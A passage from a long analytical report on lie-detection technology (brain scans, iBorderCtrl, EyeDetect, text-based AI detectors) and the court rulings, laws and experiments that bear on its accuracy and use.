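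In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the scans. It applied the same test of scientific reliability that has generally kept the polygraph out of federal courts. Its main objection was that nobody knew how often the scans were wrong outside a laboratory. Most of the research had used people aged 18 to 50 who were told to lie about something they had just done. Semrau was 63, and the billing in question had happened years before. The jury convicted him of healthcare fraud without hearing about the scans.

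The appeals court also reasoned that the prosecution had no chance to take part in the testing, and that Laken could tell only whether Semrau was truthful overall, not whether he had answered any particular question truthfully. The prosecution's absence matters because a defendant who is tested in private can leave out the tests he fails. If a guilty defendant has a 10% chance of passing each test and the errors are independent, he has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three tests.

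Lawyers already use scans to show brain injuries in sentencing hearings and compensation claims, according to Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies in the Justice System* (2026). The judges weren't objecting to brain images in general. An injury is visible on a scan, but Laken had to infer what Semrau believed from a pattern of blood flow.

### A ban that ignores consent

The Australian state of New South Wales had banned lie detectors long before either case. Its *Lie Detectors Act 1983* makes it an offence to use an instrument to measure "physiological reactions of the body", or stress in the voice, for certain purposes. These purposes include hiring and promotion, insurance, loans, compensation, and establishing whether someone has committed an offence punishable by a fine or prison. Asking someone to take such a test is also an offence. The Act binds the government and makes no exception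 for people who consent. Courts can't admit the results even if both sides agree.

It isn't certain that the Act covers recognition tests, which don't look for lies. On a literal reading it does, because the brain is part of the body and the sections that create the offences don't mention lying or lie detectors.

Read literally, the Act covers too much. Suppose a murdered woman's smartwatch recorded her heart rate, and police use the recording to show that she died while her husband was at home. They would be using a measurement of her bodily reactions to establish guilt. Parliament surely didn't mean to forbid that in 1983, so a judge might limit the Act to what its opening line describes, "certain devices commonly referred to as lie detectors". The ban might then not apply to recognition tests.

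The Act leaves other gaps. It excludes the test's output but doesn't mention objects that police find by following it up, so a judge would have to decide whether to admit the knife from the well under the general law on improperly obtained evidence. The fines are also small. A company faces at most 50 penalty units for a first offence, or about 5,500 Australian dollars at the long-standing value of 110 dollars a unit. An insurer could save far more than that by using an accurate test to reject one large false claim.

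### International recommendations

In May 2025, INTERPOL and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) held an event in Vienna on neurotechnology in criminal justice. Speakers predicted that lie detection would be more than 95% accurate within three years, according to *Reflections from the 34th Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice* (2025) by Pirate Parties International, which campaigns for civil liberties and was alarmed by what it heard. Even a test that accurate would need to be used with care. If police had 20 suspects, one of them guilty, a test that was right 95% of the time would on average flag as many innocent people as guilty ones.

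The two organisations have also been working on guidance for police and other criminal justice staff about the uses and risks of neurotechnology. INTERPOL invited submissions until November 2025 and planned to present the resulting assessment at a United Nations crime congress in Abu Dhabi in April 2026.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has made firmer but non-binding recommendations in a report on human rights and justice dated 27 August 2026. According to Inside BCI, he wants governments to ban any compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems, including lie detection and attempts to decode thoughts or memories. Voluntary tests would remain possible if the person had access to an independent lawyer of their own choosing and the right to withdraw, and courts would have to examine any claimed consent very strictly. Independent scientists would also have to validate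 a method before a court admitted its results.

Guterres's report also covers brain data collected for purposes other than testing. Signals from a gaming headset or wellness gadget could one day become evidence in court (Global Issues, *Could your brain data be used against you?*, 2026). *Selvi* might not protect the headset's owner, since nobody forced him to wear it. The New South Wales Act might, because it also prohibits using an instrument's output to establish guilt, regardless of who made the recording.

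### What an accurate test would change

If someone built a near-perfect brain test, these laws would treat the same suspect very differently:

| What happens | India after *Selvi* | American federal courts after *Semrau* | New South Wales, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police force a suspect to take the test | Unlawful | Unsettled | An offence |
| A suspect agrees and fails | The result isn't evidence, but what it leads police to can be | A judge could admit the result | An offence, and the result is inadmissible |
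| A suspect agrees and passes | The result isn't evidence in itself | A judge could admit the result if prosecutors had fair notice | An offence, and the result is inadmissible |

The ruling in *Semrau* would change most if fMRI lie detection were tested further and accepted by scientists. The judge who first recommended excluding the scans wrote that courts might then admit the method. Judges could still exclude such tests by arguing that deciding whom to believe is the jury's job. A New York judge did so in 2010 with an fMRI test of a witness in *Wilson v. Corestaff Services*.

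American courts would also have to decide whether police could force someone to take the test. Murphy points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled on this. The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers only testimony, and it isn't clear whether judges would treat brain activity like speech or like a blood sample. The question hasn't been urgent because the tests are unreliable and an unwilling person can spoil a scan, but that would change if a test were accurate and hard to resist.

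If brain tests became nearly perfect, *Selvi* would still forbid forced tests, but requiring consent would protect people much less. Today a suspect can cite bad science as a reason to refuse a BEOS test. Refusing a near-perfect test would look as bad for a suspect as for a job applicant. A magistrate can check that nobody threatened the suspect, but can't stop detectives from drawing conclusions from a refusal. New South Wales avoids this problem by making it illegal to ask someone to take a test.

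That protection would prevent innocent people from using the best evidence they had. One compromise is to let defendants present a test they have passed, but not let prosecutors present one that a defendant has failed. Jurors would then grow suspicious of any defendant who didn't present a pass. Some people would welcome that because it would mostly hurt the guilty, but they would have less reason to welcome it in a country where the crime was attending a banned meeting.

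Courts could instead allow tests only after a conviction, for prisoners who want their cases reopened. That would put less pressure on suspects, because the test would play no part in the investigation or the trial. Terry Harrington tried something similar in Iowa, where a jury had convicted him of murder in 1978. Farwell tested him in 2000 and reported that his brain didn't recognise details of the crime. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2003 because the prosecution had withheld police reports, and it didn't rule on the brain test. Recognition tests are poorly suited to old cases like his, because a guilty man might have forgotten the details after 22 years.

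## AI lie detectors at borders and in police recruitment

Polygraphs and brain scans take hours and need a trained examiner, so no government could use them on everyone who crosses a border. Cameras and software might make it possible to screen everyone. In iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial, a computer-generated policeman interviewed travellers while software analysed their faces. In 2026 the US State Department bought EyeDetect, a commercial test that infers lying from a person's eyes, to vet police recruits in Haiti.

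### A policeman on the webcam

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes how travellers in the iBorderCtrl trial uploaded a picture of their passport from home and answered questions such as "What is your surname?" while their webcam filmed them. They then received a code to show at the border. When a guard scanned it, his tablet displayed a score out of 100 for how truthful they had been.

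The software, Silent Talker, came from Manchester Metropolitan University. According to *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018), it cuts the video into one-second pieces and records 38 features of each, such as whether the left eye is half closed. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, scores each piece from -1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). The software then averages the scores for each answer. It classes an average of 0.05 or more as a lie, -0.05 or less as the truth, and anything in between as "unknown".

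James O'Shea, who runs the project, told MIT Technology Review that his team doesn't need a working model of deception: "We let the AI figure it out." The project's software therefore doesn't depend on disputed psychological theories, but the case for using it rests almost entirely on how well it does in tests.

The published test had only 32 volunteers, who packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions. Fifteen told the truth about themselves and their luggage. The other 17 had to lie, using a false identity and carrying something forbidden, such as soap powder that stood in for drugs. The researchers trained the network on 30 people, tested it on the remaining liar and truth-teller, and did this nine times with different pairs. On average, it was right 73.66% of the time for liars and 75.55% for truth-tellers.

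The results for individual liars ranged from 10% to 100%. There were only nine liars, so the margin of error on their average is roughly 26 percentage points either way, and the network may have done no better than guessing on liars. The liars had also just memorised an invented life story. The network may have learned to detect people trying to remember things, in which case it would miss a smuggler who travelled under his own name.

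O'Shea and colleagues also report accuracy of nearly 97%, but in that test the network had already trained on other clips of the same people. It could do well just by picking up the mannerisms of those the researchers had labelled as liars. In *The politics of deceptive borders*, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) of Cardiff University argue that the network very likely learned the quirks of its few volunteers even in the harder test. O'Shea's team had 86,586 one-second clips, but clips of the same person are far too similar to count as separate examples.

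### Flags that guards can't follow up

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also calculated how the software would perform at a border if it were as accurate as in the laboratory. If 50 of 1,000 travellers were lying, it would catch about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 232 honest people, so only 14% of those flagged would be lying. About one traveller in four would have to be lying for a flag to be as likely right as wrong.

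This would have defeated the project's main purpose. CORDIS's official summary, *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, lists faster crossings and lower costs among the project's aims. Questioning each of the 269 people flagged per 1,000 travellers for ten minutes would take guards about 45 hours. They could save time only by ignoring most of the flags.

A reporter for The Intercept took the lie detector test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four of her answers as lies and gave her a score of 48. The Hungarian policeman who read the result said the system had flagged her for further checks, but nobody carried them out.

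The software could have produced her result without malfunctioning. If it misjudges about a quarter of honest answers, as it did in the laboratory, an honest traveller will on average have four out of 16 answers marked as lies. If the errors are independent, only about 1% of honest travellers would have all 16 answers judged honest.

She learned her score only by filing a request under European privacy law, because travellers didn't normally see their results. Someone a guard turned away might never have known that the software was involved, and so would have had no reason to challenge it.

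### A lawsuit over the error rate

The trial ended on 31 August 2019. The CORDIS summary calls it a success that "validated the basic concept" but gives no accuracy figure for the pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. When asked about the project in the European Parliament, the Commission replied that detailed results weren't available yet (Johansson, 2020, *Parliamentary question*). Patrick Breyer, the German member of the European Parliament who had asked the questions, writes on his page *iBorderCtrl* that the Commission later admitted the project hadn't measured how many travellers the software flagged, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often for some groups.

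The omission is strange for a pilot that cost 4.5 million euros. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent 2.4 million pounds over three years on a voice-based lie detector, but it did conclude that the device wasn't useful.

Breyer had already tried to get the project's documents. In January 2019, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU*, the EU's research agency gave him one full document and part of another, and refused the rest to protect the companies' commercial interests. He sued, and in December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had to reconsider part of his request and couldn't withhold general discussions of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection. But the court let the agency withhold the companies' assessments of their own system, including what they had written about false positives and discrimination.

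Breyer appealed, arguing that taxpayers had funded the whole project and that it threatened fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. Debandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, says the judges accepted that the public had a genuine interest in publicly funded research but held that this wasn't enough by itself to override commercial secrecy. They also corrected the lower court, the General Court, on a point that could matter in later cases. The General Court had reasoned that the companies already had a duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that having a duty doesn't prove compliance, so it can't justify refusing people the documents they would need to check.

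Even complete victory wouldn't have given Breyer the number he most wanted, if the Commission was right that nobody had measured it.

No EU country is known to have adopted the lie detector. It is hard to say how much the critics influenced this. After the protests began, the Commission stopped describing iBorderCtrl as a system to speed up border crossings and called it a research project. But Breyer says the EU also funded a follow-up project, TRESSPASS, to test technology that would "assess the sincerity of the traveller".

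### EyeDetect and the Haitian police

EyeDetect is made by the Utah company Converus. The test taker reads statements on a screen and marks each as true or false while a camera tracks their eyes. Like fMRI lie detection, it is based on the assumption that lying takes extra mental effort, which should widen the pupils and change how people read. *Lyin’ Eyes*, by Cook, Hacker and colleagues, presents the University of Utah research behind the method.

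In March 2026, the State Department signed a contract worth up to $2.3 million for EyeDetect equipment and training at the American embassy in Port-au-Prince. For *U.S. State Department tapped special ops contractor to vet Haitian police*, Poulson (2026) interviewed Steven Frazer, the company's chief executive, who was in Haiti at the time. Frazer said the Haitian police wanted to hire about 5,000 officers that year and keep out people with ties to the gangs that control whole neighbourhoods. He said the tests were taking place in converted shipping containers because gangs had burned down the police headquarters.

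He put EyeDetect's accuracy at 88%. *The Most Accurate Lie Detector Available*, an advertisement on the website Corrections1, gives figures of 86% for screening and 90% for tests about a single issue. Most of the evidence for such figures comes from people close to the company. Kircher and Raskin, who review the studies in *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* (2016), disclose a financial interest in Converus, and Kircher is its chief scientist. Much of the research also relies on mock crimes. In an experiment in Patnaik's Utah dissertation, *Ocular-motor methods for detecting deception* (2015), half the participants were guilty of a pretend theft.

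Independent confirmation of EyeDetect's results is hard to find. Charles Honts, a psychologist who defends the polygraph, sits on Converus's advisory board, yet he told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that he didn't use EyeDetect. He said the data came mostly from one laboratory and that he would be reluctant to use the test in the field until other researchers had replicated the results. According to *EyeDetect*, a reference page on a British polygraph website, the American Polygraph Association hasn't validated the test.

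The most relevant field test for Haiti took place in Colombia, and Converus chose not to publish it. Kircher told WIRED that EyeDetect seemed to work on well-educated people applying to an airline but was "ineffective" on less educated applicants to security companies. This makes some sense because the test is based on reading, and a slow reader may reread a sentence because it is difficult. Schooling in Haiti is very uneven, so the 88% figure may be far too optimistic there.

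Whether the test is worth using depends heavily on that number. Suppose 20,000 people take it for the 5,000 jobs, and a fifth of them have gang ties that they lie about. If EyeDetect is right 88% of the time for both groups, 480 of the 4,000 with gang ties will pass, along with 14,080 of the others. If the police hired at random from those who passed, about 165 recruits would have gang ties, compared with 1,000 if nobody took the test, but 1,920 honest applicants would lose their chance of a job. If the test does no better than guessing for these applicants, the police will still hire about 1,000 people with gang ties, and may trust them more because they passed.

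### Why 88% doesn't become 99%

The vetting starts with EyeDetect and ends with a polygraph. Frazer said that a polygraph alone is 40% to 70% accurate but that the two together are 99% accurate, "because it's like two witnesses of the same thing".

Poulson points out that this is wrong even on Frazer's own figures. If EyeDetect is wrong 12% of the time, the polygraph is wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 3.6% of people. That is already more than 1%, and it leaves out everyone about whom the two tests disagree. With these figures they would disagree about 35% of people, and the police would need a rule for such cases:

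| Rule | Liars rejected | Honest applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Use EyeDetect alone | 88% | 88% |
| Reject anyone who fails either test | 96.4% | 61.6% |
| Reject only people who fail both tests | 61.6% | 96.4% |

Neither column reaches 99% under any of these rules. If the polygraph were about 92% accurate, rejecting anyone who fails either test would catch 99% of liars, but it would also reject about a fifth of honest applicants. The American Polygraph Association claims accuracy that high, but Frazer put the maximum at 70% while arguing that his own product was better.

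The two tests' errors probably aren't independent either. The Centre for Forensic Neuroscience notes that nobody has validated the tests together to show that they are. Fear affects the pupils as well as the pulse, so an honest but terrified recruit could easily fail both, and a calm liar could pass both. If half the liars who beat EyeDetect were certain to beat the polygraph too, about 8% of liars would get through instead of 3.6%.

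### High-risk but legal

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, would treat these systems quite differently depending on who used them. The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a few uses, including some manipulative techniques. It allows high-risk uses if the people who build and operate the systems meet a long list of duties. The next tier down mainly requires disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most other uses face no special duties.

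The Act classes AI lie detectors for police and border guards as high-risk. One of its annexes, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, lists AI systems that law enforcement authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools", and a separate entry covers migration, asylum and border control. The European Commission's guidance on the Act gives an example similar to iBorderCtrl, with border guards interviewing a traveller while an AI system analyses what he says and how he behaves. The Commission explains that people in this position are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions.

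A stricter rule, Article 5(1)(f), bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings, inferring emotions from the body counts as high-risk. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, that category would include smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate.

So a bank generally couldn't use software that looked for anxiety in its cashiers' faces, but a border guard could use the same software on a refugee. The difference is hard to defend scientifically, since software that misreads a cashier's face will also misread a refugee's. Concern about unequal power doesn't easily justify it either, because a refugee may have nowhere else to go, while a cashier can look for another job. A better argument is that states have a duty to control their borders and already question people there,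 but that would justify only a test that worked.

A vendor can't escape the high-risk rules by leaving the final decision to a border guard. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The AI Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people, and scoring a traveller's honesty would almost certainly count as profiling.

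Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act sets no minimum. Providers of police and border lie detectors can usually assess their own compliance without an outside body. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so border police would learn the error rate that Breyer couldn't get. The public might not learn it, because such systems are registered in a part of the EU's database that only authorities can see.

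These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025.

The maximum fine for breaking a ban is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaching the high-risk duties, it is 15 million euros or 3%. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a lie-detection start-up with annual sales of a million euros could be fined at most 30,000 euros for breaching the high-risk duties. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

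### Why officials wanted these tools

Officials in both cases had far more people to check than staff to check them. More than 700 million people enter the EU each year, according to The Intercept. Frazer said that each Haitian police job attracts 200 to 300 applicants, which would mean at least a million applicants for 5,000 jobs. But Converus had supplied only about 15 test stations, and each test takes 30 to 40 minutes. If the stations ran eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they could test about 50,000 people a year. Most applicants would have to drop out some other way, so it matters who chooses which applicants take the test.

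The people tested also had little power to object. Frazer said that the Haitian police could accept a 12% error rate because they would never run short of applicants, and added, "In the U.S., we don't have that luxury." When another applicant is waiting, a false alarm hardly harms the employer, and the rejected applicant bears nearly all of the harm.

The iBorderCtrl trial was voluntary for travellers. The project's website was wrong to argue that problems of discrimination and human dignity therefore "cannot occur", because software can misjudge one ethnic group more than another even when everyone tested has agreed to take part.

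Buyers depended heavily on the sellers' figures. The only published accuracy test of iBorderCtrl's lie detector came from researchers who were selling the technology through their own company. The Commission said independent experts had confirmed the science behind the proposal, but refused to release their evaluation.

The law made more of a difference in Europe than in Haiti. A reporter obtained her score under European privacy law, and a right of access to documents gave Breyer grounds to sue, though he lost much of the case. Haiti has nothing like the AI Act, and the Act wouldn't stop a European company from selling a similar product there, because it covers systems sold or used in the EU. Private firms have exploited similar gaps before. Converus told WIRED that McDonald's and FedEx, among others, had used EyeDetect in Panama and Guatemala in ways that would have been illegal in the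 United States.

Haiti's police still have a strong reason to screen recruits, because an officer who works for a gang can get his colleagues killed. A cheaper way to test whether EyeDetect helps would be to let a random sample of recruits who fail it continue through the ordinary background checks, and see whether investigators find gang ties more often among them than among those who passed.

### If the software worked

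The Act would permit an accurate lie detector at the border and would probably make it easier to sell. Most of the duties for high-risk systems are about finding and controlling errors, and a near-perfect system would make few of them.

The Act doesn't authorise anyone to use a lie detector, however. Its entry on migration, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers lie detectors only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law. The companies behind iBorderCtrl knew they needed such a law. Their communications plan, quoted on Breyer's page, says that "a statutory legal basis will be required" and proposes approaching members of parliament and border authorities to encourage one. Their opponents can now argue that the technology doesn't work, but they would need other arguments against an accurate detector.

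The EU's ban at work may not cover every lie detector, because it applies only to systems that infer emotions. Silent Talker's designers assume that liars show stress, anxiety and even delight at fooling someone, so an employer who used it would probably break the law. EyeDetect's makers say that it measures mental effort, which isn't obviously an emotion. A future device that detected disbelief directly might not infer any emotion. An employer could argue that either device was high-risk, like other AI systems for choosing staff, rather than banned. If the EU wants to keep lie detectors out of job interviews however well they work, it should name them in the ban.

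Even a very accurate lie detector at the border would need rules about what happens to the people it flags. If it tested 700 million entrants a year and cleared 99.99% of honest ones, it would still wrongly flag about 70,000 people. That would be tolerable if each of them had a short conversation with a guard, but not if the software turned them away automatically.

Such a test would greatly help some travellers. A refugee who fled without papers often has only her own story to offer, and a detector could show that she believed it. But officials could also use it to ask whether she had ever worked illegally or which relatives had helped her travel, and the Act doesn't limit the questions. A law that allowed accurate tests at the border could limit them to the facts that decide her claim and let her refuse without penalty, though the right to refuse would be hard to enforce once most other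 applicants were taking the test.

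## An experiment on accusing others with an algorithm's help

If lie-detection software worked on ordinary text, anyone could run it on a colleague's excuse, a seller's description or a politician's speech. At present, people rarely call one another liars, even when they have doubts. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether software would change that. They gave some people a lie detector and left others to judge for themselves.

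### Weekend plans, true and false

The researchers first collected lies. In January 2022 they paid 986 people online to describe something they truly planned to do the next weekend. Each writer then saw several other people's plans, picked out the ones they wouldn't be carrying out, and had to describe one of those as their own. They would earn £2 if a later reader believed it. In an example that von Schenk and colleagues reprint, a liar worries that ice storms might close the airport before a trip to Disney World. Research assistants removed writers who hadn't followed the instructions, which left 1,536 statements, half of them lies.

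The team then trained BERT, an open-source language model from Google, to tell lies from true statements. They split the statements into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. It was right 67% of the time, but it too often flagged true statements as lies. Of the 510 statements the team used in the main experiment, it flagged 206 of the 255 lies (81%) and 120 of the 255 true statements (47%).

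In May 2023, each of 2,040 Americans judged whether one statement was true or a lie. The researchers told them that half of all the statements were lies. Each judge received £1.20 for taking part and another 50p for a correct answer. Any accusation, correct or not, put the bonus of the statement's writer at risk, while a judge who accused falsely lost only the chance of 50p.

The researchers randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four conditions:

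- No tool. These judges didn't know that a detector existed.
- Automatic verdict. The software's verdict ("true" or "false") appeared whether they wanted it or not.
- Verdict for sale. They could buy the verdict for 5p.
- Sale refused. They could ask to buy the verdict, but the researchers always said it was unavailable and refunded the money.

The refusals show how often people who want a verdict would accuse without one.

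### What the accusation rates measure

| Condition | Judges who accused | Judges who were right | True statements called lies, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19% | 46% | 58 |
| Automatic verdict | 30% | 56% | 61 |
| Verdict for sale | 32% | 51% | 79 |
| Sale refused | 23% | 48% | 63 |

Of the judges who bought a verdict, 58% made an accusation, compared with 19% of judges who had no tool. But only 160 judges, or 31% of those who had the option, bought one, and they may have been more suspicious to begin with. A fairer comparison is with the judges who tried to buy a verdict and couldn't, 28% of whom made an accusation. Judges who chose not to buy a verdict made accusations about as often as those with no tool, so offering the tool raised the overall accusation rate only from 19% to 32%.

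The 58% also reflects how often this particular software labeled statements false, which it did for 64% of them. Among the buyers, 85% of those who saw the verdict "false" made an accusation, as did 6% of those who saw "true". If the software had flagged only 20% of statements and buyers had followed it just as closely, about 21% of them would have made an accusation, less than the 28% among people whose request the researchers refused. A detector that flags few statements might therefore reduce accusations.

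Judges who saw the software's verdict automatically were much less likely to follow it. They followed it 57% of the time overall, and 87% of the time when the verdict was "true". A press release on idw, a German science news service, says that only 40% of them followed the advice, but that figure covers only verdicts that a statement was false.

According to von Schenk and colleagues, the people who wouldn't have asked for a verdict simply ignored it. The numbers fit this well. If 31% of judges treated a flag as the buyers did, and the other 69% accused at their usual rate of about 20%, then 40% of flagged statements would lead to an accusation:

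$$0.31 \times 85\% + 0.69 \times 20\% \approx 40\%$$

That is the rate the researchers observed. Paying 5p apparently didn't make people more obedient.

The Advanced Science News headline *AI lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations, study finds* is right about the judges who could buy the algorithm's verdict. They wrongly accused 79 truthful writers, compared with 58 without the tool, though the increase is only just larger than chance would easily explain. When judges were shown the verdict automatically, false accusations hardly rose, while correct accusations rose from 40 to 94.

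### Who takes the blame

The researchers use truth-default theory to explain why people are reluctant to accuse others. The theory holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. The researchers add that a false accusation harms both the accused and the accuser, who has to answer for it. A machine's verdict gives people a reason to be suspicious and may let the accuser shift the blame to the machine.

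The judges were clearly reluctant to accuse, since they did so only 19% of the time despite knowing that half the statements were lies. A habit of believing people or an unwillingness to cost a stranger money probably explains this better than fear of having to answer for a mistake, because they were judging strangers online and would never have to face them.

The evidence for blame-shifting is weaker. Judges who said they would feel guilty about a false accusation were no more likely to ask for a verdict, and the experiment never varied who would be held responsible. Judges were more likely to ask for one if they thought the software was better than the average person, or better than themselves. A simpler explanation is that the judges who bought verdicts didn't know how to spot a lie and thought the software could.

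The judges had little information for deciding whether to buy a verdict. The researchers told them that the software did better than people on average but, as *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) notes, did not tell them that it was right 67% of the time. A judge who would otherwise have guessed would gain from buying a verdict only if the software was right more than 60% of the time.

### If the detector were better

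*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do with a more accurate tool. No such tool existed, so the researchers made up a detector, and because they knew which statements were true, they could choose how often it was right. They analysed the answers of 373 people, who each read ten statements about operations, car accidents or missed deadlines. Some people saw verdicts from a detector that was right 89% of the time, others from one that was right 54% of the time, and the researchers told them which they had.

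People discounted both detectors' accusations. When the better detector flagged a statement as a lie, they rated the statement 17 points more truthful than it did, on a 100-point scale from certain lie to certain truth. Their ratings differed from the detector's by only 3 points when it judged a statement true. These adjustments made people less accurate than the detector alone. On an index where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, people using the detector scored 0.76, while the detector alone scored 0.90.

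Loconte and colleagues also found that people moved further from a verdict the more confident it was. The scale may explain some of this, because someone who ignored the detector and always answered near the middle would be furthest from its most confident verdicts.

These people saw every verdict whether they wanted it or not, and nothing depended on their answers. Neither experiment shows what people would do with an accurate detector that they had chosen to use. Nor do they show what happens over time, as users discover a detector's mistakes and liars learn to write around it. (The model of speakers who adjust their lying suggests that this could matter a great deal.)

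Political use would differ from the experiment in other ways. Few people have strong feelings about a stranger's weekend plans, but a voter might believe every flag on the other party's candidate and dismiss those on her own party's. Lies might also be less common than in the experiment, where half the statements were false. If one statement in ten were a lie, the 2024 study's software would be right about only 16% of the statements it flagged.

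### How well language models spot lies

Newer language models have not yet made text-based lie detection much more accurate. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 models tested on 97 sets of statements. Average accuracy, adjusted as if half the statements were lies, was 74%. Large language models, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, did about one percentage point worse than older statistical methods. Smaller models such as BERT did about 3.5 points better than those methods, probably because researchers had trained them specifically on lies.

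Even 74% may be too high. Accuracy fell by about five points when researchers tested a model on a different set of statements from the one it was trained on, and they did this for only about a quarter of models. Fake reviews were the most common subject. In the most widely reused dataset, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid writers produced the fakes, so a model could do well by learning to tell holidaymakers from paid writers.

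The 2026 review suggests that accuracy has hit a ceiling of 70% to 75%, since methods that rely on trained human coders reach about the same level. I would treat that as describing past research rather than a limit on what is possible, because the review's search for studies ended in March 2025, before many of today's models existed.

A newer test was no more encouraging. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four language models judge whether 700 statements were honest, including court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people usually are. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, so a newer one might do better.

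Markowitz and Levine also told the models to follow one of seven theories of deception. The choice of theory made little difference to accuracy but greatly changed how often the models accused people. Models that followed truth-default theory called 12% of statements lies. Those that followed the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check, called 68% lies. Whoever writes a detector's instructions can therefore greatly change how often it accuses people without making it more accurate. If users followed the detector as often as the buyers in the 2024 experiment did, most of the statements it called lies would lead to accusations.

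Many lies may also leave no trace in writing. In Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, volunteers argued for a claim and reported whether they believed it. A text counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whatever the facts were. Models that did well on other sets of statements did little better than guessing on these. The language models often treated factual accuracy as a sign of honesty, so they would probably have classified Sartre's prisoner as honest if his statement had looked true. But the volunteers were arguing for a position they had been given, with nothing at stake, which is closer to a school debate than to lying to the police.

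### How a voluntary test becomes compulsory

Once honest people volunteer for an accurate test, others face pressure to take it too. This is an example of what the law professor Peppet (2011) calls unraveling in *Unraveling Privacy*. People with clean medical records or impressive credit scores, for instance, want to reveal them to get better treatment. Others then have to reveal theirs too, because silence looks bad.

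Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan apply for similar jobs at a warehouse. Ann has never stolen from an employer, Ben has stolen a little, Cara more and Dan a lot. If the warehouse knew this, it would pay them £40,000, £30,000, £20,000 and £10,000 respectively. It can't tell them apart, so it offers each the average, £25,000. Then a free and perfectly accurate lie detector test becomes available.

Ann takes the test and gets £40,000. The employer now knows that anyone untested isn't Ann, so it lowers its offer to the other three to their average, £20,000. Ben then takes the test to get £30,000. That leaves Cara and Dan with an offer of £15,000, and Cara takes the test to get £20,000. Dan never takes it, but the employer can infer his result and offers him £10,000.

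Nobody forced Cara to take the test, but she earns £5,000 less than she did before it existed. Her consent shows only that she would have earned even less if she had refused. The four still earn £100,000 in total, so the test has moved money from Cara and Dan to Ann and Ben.

The process can stop early if taking the test has a drawback for the applicants, such as a fee, lost time or embarrassment. If $c$ measures that drawback for an applicant worth $v$ to the employer, she takes the test only if $v-c$ is more than the average worth of the untested applicants, including herself.

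| Cost of the test to each applicant | Who takes it | Offer to each untested applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Less than £5,000 | Ann, Ben and Cara | £10,000 |
| £5,000 to £10,000 | Ann and Ben | £15,000 |
| £10,000 to £15,000 | Ann | £20,000 |
| More than £15,000 | Nobody | £25,000 |

A quick test on a phone would cost far less than £5,000, so cost alone probably wouldn't protect Dan. Other things could stop the process:

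- Some honest people can't take the test, or refuse on principle. Suppose each applicant has an equally honest twin whose medication makes the test impossible, and the employer can't tell who takes the medication. Ann and Ben still volunteer. But the remaining six are worth about £21,700 on average, so Cara does better by staying untested.
- The test makes too many mistakes. If the employer paid £40,000 to anyone who passed and £10,000 to anyone who failed, and the test wrongly failed 47% of honest people, as the software in the 2024 experiment did, Ann could expect about £25,900. That is barely more than she gets without it. A more accurate test would give her a much stronger reason to volunteer.
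- Employers don't look at the results. Two-thirds of the judges in the experiment wouldn't pay 5p for a verdict. Employers have more reason to look, since one that pays Dan £25,000 loses £15,000.
- The law stops employers from using the results, as the American law of 1988 does for most private employers.

Unraveling could also help a ruler who isn't allowed to force his ministers to take a loyalty test. If he let them volunteer, the most devoted minister would go first, and the next most devoted would follow to avoid suspicion. A minister who disagreed with a single policy might soon have to choose between taking the test and revealing that disagreement, or refusing and looking like an enemy. A law to protect ministers would have to stop the ruler from seeing the results of voluntary tests, as well as from making tests mandatory.

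## Chatbots that change political beliefs

Language models are mediocre at detecting lies but have become good at changing people's beliefs. In experiments since 2024, text conversations of around ten minutes have shifted people's views on conspiracy theories, election candidates and government policy. The best models are now more persuasive than debate champions. However, most of the effect fades within months, and most of the evidence comes from paid participants.

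### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

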